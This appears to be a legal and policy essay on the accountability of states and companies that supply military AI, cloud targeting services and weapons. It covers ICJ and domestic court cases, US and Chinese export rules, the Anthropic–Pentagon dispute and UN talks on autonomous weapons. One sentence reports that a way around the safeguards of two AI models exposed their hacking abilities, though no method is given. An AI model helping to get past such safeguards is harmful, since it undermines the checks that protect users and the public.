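Suppose Norland, the invented supplier from the opening section, runs a cloud service that uses drone video and phone data from Sudmark's army to produce a daily list of buildings, ranked by likely military value. Sudmark's officers choose about ten a day to attack. Over two years, UN investigators have found 44 of 7,300 strikes unlawful, or 0.6 per cent. Then a strike on a highly ranked building kills 40 civilians.

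| Element | How a claim against Norland stands |
|---|---|
| Sudmark acted unlawfully | Depends on what its officers checked |
| Norland's help was significant | Strong, if records show the building on the list |
| Norland knew the circumstances | Good for the pattern, poor for this strike |
| Norland intended the act | Fails if intent means purpose |
| The act would be unlawful for Norland too | Met, since both are bound by the Geneva Conventions |
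| Arms Trade Treaty | Does not apply, because the service is not a listed item |

The claim against Norland, the supplier, can fail because the client's strike may have been lawful. The law of war judges commanders by what they reasonably believed at the time. If the software wrongly marked the building as a barracks and the officer checked it carefully, the strike may be a mistake and not a violation. Norland would then have aided no unlawful act, even though its own error caused the deaths. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so an officer who approved the building after 20 seconds is in a worse position, and the case against Norland is easier to make.

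Knowledge is harder to establish. Norland knew nothing about this building, but it knew Sudmark's record. If each strike has a 0.6 per cent chance of being unlawful, the chance that all 300 strikes in a month are lawful is 0.994 to the power of 300, or about 16 per cent. Over three months it is below 1 per cent. Norland can therefore be practically certain that it will help with some unlawful strike, even though any given strike is very probably lawful. The true rate is surely higher, because investigators don't find every unlawful strike.

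The law is unsettled on whether that kind of certainty counts under Article 16. Almost any army that fights long enough commits some violations, so a rule based on the total alone would forbid most military help, including help to a country defending itself. A pattern is better evidence of what the supplier knows. If most of the 44 strikes hit family homes at night, and the service keeps ranking family homes at night, Norland knows a good deal about the next strike. Once it has read the report on the 40 deaths, it can't claim ignorance about later strikes of the same kind.

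If intent means purpose, none of this helps the claimant. If a private company runs the service, Article 16 does not apply to the company. Norland's government would be responsible only for company conduct it had directed or for its own failure to act.

### Nicaragua v. Germany

No international court has yet ruled on a supplier's responsibility for the war in Gaza. Nicaragua asked the ICJ to do so in March 2024, accusing Germany of failing to prevent genocide and of breaching the Geneva Conventions by continuing to arm and support Israel. Germany supplied 31 per cent of Israel's major arms imports in 2021–25, second only to the United States, according to *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), a guide by Law for Palestine, an advocacy group that supports the case.

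In April 2024 the International Court of Justice refused by 15 votes to 1 to order urgent measures against Germany. In *The Court finds that the circumstances do not require the exercise*, it also reminded all states of their obligations on transferring arms to parties to a conflict. The refusal relied on what Germany had told the judges about its licensing system and about a sharp fall in the value of its licences since November 2023. Peoples Dispatch's *Did Germany mislead the World Court?* cites a report by the magazine Stern and Drop Site News that the German defence ministry later admitted withholding detailed figures on exports from its armed forces' own stocks, citing confidentiality clauses in its contracts. Peoples Dispatch is a left-wing outlet with a clear view of the war, but the ministry reportedly made the admission in a court case over press access, where it had little reason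 to invent it.

Germany has since objected that the court should not hear the case. It argues that it had no proper legal dispute with Nicaragua when the suit began, and that some claims fall outside the period for which it accepts the court's jurisdiction. The objection that matters most for other suppliers relies on the Monetary Gold principle, named after a 1954 case in which the judges declined to rule on gold taken from Rome because they would have had to judge the conduct of Albania, which was not a party. Opinio Juris' *Corroded Monetary Gold (Part II)* (2024) explains that Germany treats Israel as an indispensable party, as Albania was in that case. Nicaragua answers that its case is about Germany's own conduct.

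The objection is strongest against a claim under Article 16, which cannot succeed unless the client broke the law. A client can therefore protect its supplier by not taking part in the case. A test based only on risk would avoid this problem, since judges would need to decide only what the exporter should have expected.

The hearings on the objections ended on 10 September 2026. McIntyre (2026), in *Schrödinger's Breach*, says they raised "particularly knotty procedural questions". The court had apparently not ruled by early December. South Africa's separate genocide case against Israel, which could supply the missing finding, will probably not reach a full hearing until late 2029 (van den Berg 2026, *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case*). Germany suspended arms exports to Israel for a few months in 2025 and then resumed them.

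### The F-35 cases in the Netherlands and Britain

Israel flies the F-35, an American fighter jet whose parts come from several countries. Campaigners sued the Dutch and British governments over those parts and got different results, mainly because the two legal systems treat treaties differently.

Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025) describes a warehouse in the Netherlands that holds American-supplied F-35 parts for Israel and other countries. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court found a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations of the law of war, and ordered the government to stop exporting them there. The Dutch Supreme Court (2025) held that the lower judges should not have assessed the risk themselves. But a Dutch decree binds ministers to the criteria of the Arms Trade Treaty and EU export rules,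 so it ordered the minister to reassess the licence within six weeks using the clear-risk test. Ministers de Vries and van Weel then told parliament that the cabinet was keeping Israel excluded and would review the decision again within six months. They stressed that the order did not affect deliveries to other countries, so parts could still reach Israel through warehouses elsewhere.

A critique in Verfassungsblog (2025) accepts that judges should ask only whether a minister could reasonably have reached the decision, but argues that a different reading of the treaty rules might have changed part of the result.

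The British government concluded in September 2024 that Israel was not committed to complying with the law of war, and that there was a clear risk of misuse. It suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, but exempted F-35 parts sent to a shared international pool because it judged that interrupting the pool would harm NATO and international security. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, argued that the exemption broke Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, the Arms Trade Treaty and the Genocide Convention.

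The judges did not decide whether it did. In June 2025 the High Court ruled that those treaties are not part of domestic law, and that weighing national security against the risk is the government's task. The export policy does mention the Arms Trade Treaty, but the minister had openly departed from that policy, so the judges had no rule of domestic law to test the decision against. In November the Court of Appeal found that an appeal had no real prospect of success. The judges also accepted that states do not consistently stop supplying a country once they have assessed that it is not committed to the law of war, which weakens any claim that customary international law requires them to.

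Campaigners could bring both cases because the parts needed an export licence, which gave them a ministerial decision to challenge. If a supplier needs no licence to rent out storage or translation software, campaigners may have no such decision to challenge.

### Cisco and the victims of surveillance

The leading case on a company's help with surveillance was a lawsuit against Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999, sued in 2011. They alleged that Cisco engineers in California designed a Chinese internet surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to identify believers, whom officials then tortured. They also alleged that Cisco later created a video system with facial recognition that became a main way of finding believers at protests. The case never reached trial, so these allegations remain unproven, though the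 judges had to assume they were true.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* on 23 June 2026. Six of the nine justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that gives federal courts jurisdiction over foreigners' claims for breaches of international law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that only Congress should create such rights, and that these suits endanger foreign policy because they usually require judges to examine a foreign government's conduct. Because the plaintiffs had no right to sue over the breach itself, they could not sue over assistance with it. The justices also held, by eight votes to one, that the Torture Victim Protection Act, which allows suits against those who subject someone to torture, does not cover those who assist.

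The outcome therefore did not depend on what Cisco knew or wanted. The company had asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether knowledge is enough for liability or whether a plaintiff must prove purpose, but the Court declined to take up that question.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* is right that foreign victims have lost their main federal claim against American suppliers. Few had won a final judgment, but a number had obtained large settlements, and the ruling removes much of the pressure on suppliers to settle. Victims can still try ordinary injury claims or courts in other countries. In 2021 French judges placed executives of Amesys, which had sold internet surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, under formal investigation for complicity in torture.

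No court appears to have ruled yet on an AI targeting service, or on a cloud company's role in a strike. The complaint to the Dutch regulator about Microsoft hosting an Israeli permit app is the closest proceeding, and it concerns personal data.

### America's own checks

American law sets its own conditions on military aid, which the government applies without any court. The best known is the Leahy law, which bars assistance to a unit of foreign security forces if the US government has credible information that the unit committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or extrajudicial killing. The unit becomes eligible again if its own government takes effective steps to punish those responsible.

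The law is much better suited to a battalion that receives rifles than to an army that rents software. It covers only assistance, so it does not apply to a client that pays for its own cloud contract. It also applies to each unit separately, and the analysts who run a ranking model may be in a different unit from the pilots who act on its list. If the pilots commit the violation, the analysts can keep the software.

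A separate law has required end-use monitoring of exported arms since 1996. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme tracks weapons that the government sells to other governments, while the State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks commercial sales. Inspectors confirm that the buyer is genuine, stores the equipment safely and has not passed it on. For sensitive items such as shoulder-fired missiles, they compare serial numbers. These checks can catch re-export, but neither programme tries to establish whom the buyer used the weapons against. A supplier could monitor a client's use of a cloud account more easily than its use of a missile.

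In February 2024 President Biden's National Security Memorandum 20 required countries receiving American weapons to give written assurances that they would obey the law of war and would not arbitrarily block American-backed humanitarian aid. The State Department had to judge whether the assurances were credible and report to Congress. That May it reported that Israel had probably used American weapons in ways inconsistent with its legal obligations or with best practice for protecting civilians. But it accepted Israel's assurances, while noting that Israel had not shared complete information on whether American weapons were involved in particular strikes.

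The Trump administration withdrew the memorandum in February 2025. The Leahy law and the other statutes still apply, but the written assurances and the reports based on them ended.

### When the client holds the logs

Software that ranks targets leaves no fragments for investigators to identify, as a bomb does. To show that software contributed to a strike, a claimant needs to know which version of the model ran, what data it used, what score it produced, and who looked at the result and for how long. If the system is installed on the client's machines, all of this information is stored there. If it is a cloud service, the provider may hold the records but decline to read them, as Microsoft did in its inquiry.

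The ICJ can't search a ministry or compel it to hand over files, but it can draw inferences. In 1949, in a case about British warships that had struck mines in Albanian waters, it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the territory. A claimant could argue that an army's exclusive control of its servers justifies the same treatment, but the judges may be wary of drawing conclusions from secrecy that every army practises.

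Contract terms could preserve the evidence without giving the supplier the client's secrets. The client would keep every log and model version for, say, ten years. Each night its system would compute a fingerprint of that day's log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single entry, and send only the fingerprint to an independent body. After a credible allegation, an auditor with a security clearance would read the original log on the client's premises and recompute the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had edited the log since that night. Officers might have left out entries, so the auditor would also compare the log with the times and places of known strikes. If the client refused entry, the supplier could suspend the service.

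Contract terms that let suppliers audit a client's records would also help honest clients, because a log can show that an officer spent half an hour checking a building. Clients at war would still resist such terms, and Israel's Nimbus contract reportedly forbids the providers from suspending service at all. Suppliers also have a reason not to insist on audits. Where liability depends on knowledge, an audit could make them liable for misuse they could otherwise say they did not know about. Lawmakers could remove that advantage by treating a supplier that declined to ask for records as if it had read them.

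## What suppliers promise about military AI and what they license

Courts can seldom hold a supplier accountable, so much depends on the limits that suppliers accept voluntarily. The United States, China and Russia have each taken public positions on military AI, and each decides which exports to allow and on what conditions.

### The American declaration of 2023

In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the United States presented a legally non-binding Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the declaration. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, and Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024)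 gives a total of 54 by the following March.

According to the commentary, the ten measures apply to weapons and also to software that supports commanders' decisions or combines intelligence, which would include Maven. They include legal reviews, senior oversight, testing, training to prevent over-reliance on machines, and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

None of the ten measures mentions transfers. Endorsing states agree to apply them when "developing, deploying, or using" military AI, and nearly all of them concern a state's own forces. For example, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit how a system was built, but according to the commentary, nobody outside that state's defence establishment needs to be able to. The measures therefore give a client that receives a targeting system no right to examine it, and they don't require the supplier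 to ask how the client uses it.

The declaration's testing provision arguably covers systems built for export, since building them is still development. But it applies only to testing within a system's "well-defined uses", and a transfer often changes the use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A supplier could test such a model thoroughly at home, transfer it to an army in a desert country and still comply fully with the declaration.

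### American export rules since 2025

President Trump's April 2025 order on foreign arms sales revived his 2018 arms transfer policy, under which the United States refuses a sale if it has actual knowledge that the buyer will use the arms for atrocities. President Biden's 2023 policy had required refusal if such use was more likely than not. The revived standard does not block a sale when officials think such use is probable but lack actual knowledge of it.

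The same order required officials to reconsider limits under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement among 35 states. Its members apply a strong presumption against exporting missiles or drones that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. The American Reaper drone exceeds both figures. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review exports of large drones the way it reviews those of crewed aircraft, which the regime does not cover. This changed Washington's interpretation of the regime but not the text. The motive was partly commercial, since China sells armed drones and is not a member. The change is unrelated to AI, because the rule applies equally to Reapers with and without targeting software.

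Another order in February 2026 gave priority to buyers that spend on their own defence, are in important locations or help to expand American arms production. It also told departments to look for ways to streamline end-use monitoring and approval of transfers to third parties, the two checks most likely to catch a diversion like the one to Sudan.

The American AI exports programme, which Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes whole packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Companies propose packages, the Commerce Department selects some, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. The order gives civilian examples such as health care and farming. The packages must comply with export controls, but the order sets no separate condition on how a buyer's army may use the computing power, which is the kind of general-purpose service Israel's army needed.

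### Anthropic, Minab and Somalia

How the United States uses military AI is a rough guide to what it will demand of others. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The refusal shows that Washington, as a customer, rejects the kind of end-use condition it imposes on buyers of its weapons. It does not show that the Pentagon planned either use, and it broke no promise, because the 2023 declaration permits autonomous weapons if senior officials oversee them.

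In September 2026, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. If a supplier's influence over a model endangers the Pentagon, it must endanger a foreign army at least as much, since that army depends on both the company and Washington.

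During the war in Iran, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says that press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any part. If the intelligence was out of date, software's most likely role was to speed up the process so much that people could not catch the error in time.

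Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the military ignored the declaration's measure on over-reliance. But endorsing states also agreed to publish appropriate information on how they apply the measures, and nine months after the deaths there was still no public account.

The evidence from Somalia is older and covers more strikes. In *Maven's dawn*, published by Airwars, Shabibi (2026) reports that civilian harm there increased after Maven arrived. American forces introduced Maven's models at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, after training them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Colin Carroll, who led the integration, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than other American wars of the time.

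Information about which strikes used Maven is still classified, so researchers can compare the years before and after it arrived, but they can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. In March 2017, Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, and the campaign then intensified. More strikes would probably have killed more civilians whatever software the analysts used. The study undermines the claim that AI made the campaign more careful, but it can't show that AI made it worse.

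During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two farm labourers and cost a third his right arm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander wrongly judged the people inside to be a threat. Better detection had given him another opportunity to make that mistake. The American military rejected the survivor's claim.

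### The licence order on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*).

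A way around the models' safeguards that exposed their hacking abilities reportedly prompted the order. Until then the United States had controlled AI mainly through chips, and Graylin and Rosenwasser write that it had never applied export controls to a model. Foreign customers' remote use of American software had generally not counted as an export. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

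A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. On 30 June, after 18 days by Compliance Week's count, the department lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned worldwide the next day with tighter safeguards. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

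Whether a contract can protect a client's access depends on who decides to cut it off. Microsoft chose to close some of the Israeli army's accounts, and a customer can try to prevent such a choice by contract, as Israel reportedly did with Amazon and Google. No contract with a company could have stopped the June order, because the company had to obey it. Allied governments and businesses, which the order did not single out, lost access because of a flaw in the safeguards and a missing nationality check, and they could not have prevented this by acting differently.

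The order is weaker evidence about military feeds, because Fable and Mythos are general-purpose models sold commercially, while a government that receives targeting data negotiates directly with Washington and can offer something in return. Software on the client's own machines would also have kept working. But clients increasingly want language models for translation and analysis, and the strongest of these run in American data centres.

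Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access are even less credible for AI, because the models belong to private firms with duties to shareholders and creditors. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own hardware and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, in reserve. An American order can't delete a model that a ministry has already copied, but the ministry would still depend on the developer for new versions.

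### China's papers and its controls

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warned in August 2026 that Beijing could restrict future ones. On 16 October that year, China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register sales of the listed technologies in advance.

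The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It also exempts technology that is already public. If the final list includes recognition models, running one on local servers at a command centre in Kampala might require a licence. MizarVision's labelled pictures of American bases would not, because anyone can see them on a website.

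China has promised more about transfers than the United States has. In a position paper on military AI submitted to the UN in December 2021, China called on major powers not to seek absolute military advantage and to keep weapons under human control. It also called for measures to reduce the risk of proliferation. Older Chinese rules allow arms exports only if they serve the buyer's legitimate self-defence, do not harm regional peace and do not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. The Norinco bomb that fell near al-Malha is very hard to reconcile with the condition on regional peace, even if the Emirates bought it and China never dealt with Sudan's Rapid Support Forces.

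China controls exports of civilian drones separately. Since September 2023 Chinese exporters have needed a licence for drones above certain specifications and for some engines, cameras and radios. They may not export any civilian drone that they know the buyer will use for military purposes. Even so, both armies in Ukraine have used large numbers of Chinese hobby drones. In May 2025 Zelensky said that China had stopped sales of the popular Mavic model to Ukraine but not to Russia. If he is right, China has used its ban on exports for military use to favour Russia. China denies supplying lethal weapons to either side.

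China's position on autonomous weapons also does not restrict its exports. A paper it submitted to the UN in 2018 counts a weapon as autonomous only if it has several features at once, including that nobody can stop it once it starts and that it learns to exceed human expectations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues object to thresholds like this because they exclude most weapons now in use. No drone that China is known to have sold comes close to meeting the Chinese definition.

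### The 2026 summit in Spain

The meeting at The Hague in 2023 was the first in a series called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, signed its declaration of 20 principles, but the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had backed the previous text in Seoul in 2024.

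| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Drafted it | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Not invited |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| UN weapons conference, Geneva, 2026 | Joined the consensus; had wanted optional guidelines | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus after blocking formal talks |

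The principles Reuters described cover human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, testing, training and sharing information about national oversight. Like the American declaration, they deal with how a state runs its own systems, and none concerns sales.

### Russia and the Geneva conference

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Countries including Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. In 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution urging progress towards negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a campaign for a treaty. Russia and the United States voted against it.

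In September 2026 an expert group agreed by consensus on a report containing possible rules, its chairman told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the convention's review conference in November open treaty negotiations. Russia blocked formal negotiations there all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

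Early on 21 November, the conference agreed only to "elaborate", by 2028, an instrument that may or may not be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

Unlike the summit texts, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft rules from December 2025, covers transfers. It would bar states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war. It would also require states to act against violations by people under their jurisdiction, which could include company staff.

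This ban on transfers is very narrow because the draft's definition covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In Maven, Lavender and Gospel, people formally approve the target. The drones at Nyala, as far as anyone has shown, fly to places their crews choose, and satellite pictures are not weapons. None of the great-power transfers described in the six cases would clearly have broken the rule.

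In August, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for additions, including a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It warned that armed groups may acquire and modify such weapons, and that the weapons could spread into policing. Russia's delegates conceded very little, so Russia made very few promises that its help to Iran could contradict.

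### Whether irresponsible supply destroys credibility

Critics of the arms trade often argue that a great power that equips abusive clients destroys the credibility of its own promises about AI. This is true only if the supplier made a promise that covers what it supplied. Other governments must also learn what the client did and blame the supplier as well as the client. They must then conclude that the supplier's other promises are worth less and act differently as a result, for example by refusing to sign a treaty or by buying elsewhere.

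Few of the suppliers' promises about military AI cover supplying it to other countries. The American declaration does not mention transfers, so cloud services for Israel's army did not breach it. Russia has promised almost nothing. China has rules on arms exports, which are plainly hard to reconcile with the diversion to Sudan. Counting only broken promises makes China look worst and Russia best, which rewards the government that promised least. Other governments may judge by the purpose of a promise rather than its wording, in which case the American record in Gaza would count more heavily against the United States.

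Evidence about one kind of conduct is an even weaker guide to another kind. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the American political scientist Daryl Press studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the 1930s and the early Cold War. He concluded that they looked at the opponent's power and interests in the current crisis and paid little attention to whether it had kept its word before. In contrast, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Both works are about willingness to fight, so they bear only indirectly on promises of restraint. But even if reputation matters, observers should learn most from cases like their own.

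Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a supplier is reliable, meaning that it will keep data flowing to friends in a crisis. The government then learns that the supplier has armed an abusive client. If 50 per cent of reliable suppliers and 60 per cent of unreliable ones would do so, the estimate falls only to about 56 per cent. Suppose instead it learns that the supplier has cut off an ally without warning. If 5 per cent of reliable suppliers and 40 per cent of unreliable ones would do that, the estimate falls to about 16 per cent.

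Recent reactions fit this pattern fairly well. After the June order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI instead, which would defeat the purpose of the American exports programme. CEPA, a Washington think tank, also thinks the damage will be hard to undo. Both are forecasts, and neither cites buyers who have left. Europe's decision to build its own navigation satellites favours Press, because Washington's power to deny the signal was enough to prompt it, without a broken promise.

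At the Geneva talks, too, what the United States gains from autonomous weapons and how it had voted before were a better guide to its position than its arms sales. The United States, Japan and others had already blocked progress towards binding rules in 2021, according to The Japan Times (2021). That was under President Biden, before the war in Gaza and the 2023 declaration. Washington opposed binding rules again in 2026 under a very different president.

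Irresponsible supply can still make a supplier less credible on closely related matters. If Beijing asks a buyer to promise not to re-export drones and then does nothing when bombs reach Darfur, the next buyer has good reason to think the promise is a formality. The same conduct may even attract governments that expect criticism and want a supplier that will not cut them off. The Emirates have kept finding sellers despite years of published evidence about Sudan.

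Clients and treaty partners therefore want opposite things from a supplier, and a supplier that shows it will enforce its limits has to expect some clients to leave. When Microsoft closed accounts that Unit 8200 used, it gave outsiders some evidence that it enforces its terms. It also gave all defence ministries that rent its services a reason to copy their own data elsewhere, and Israel's ministry now wants a smaller contract.
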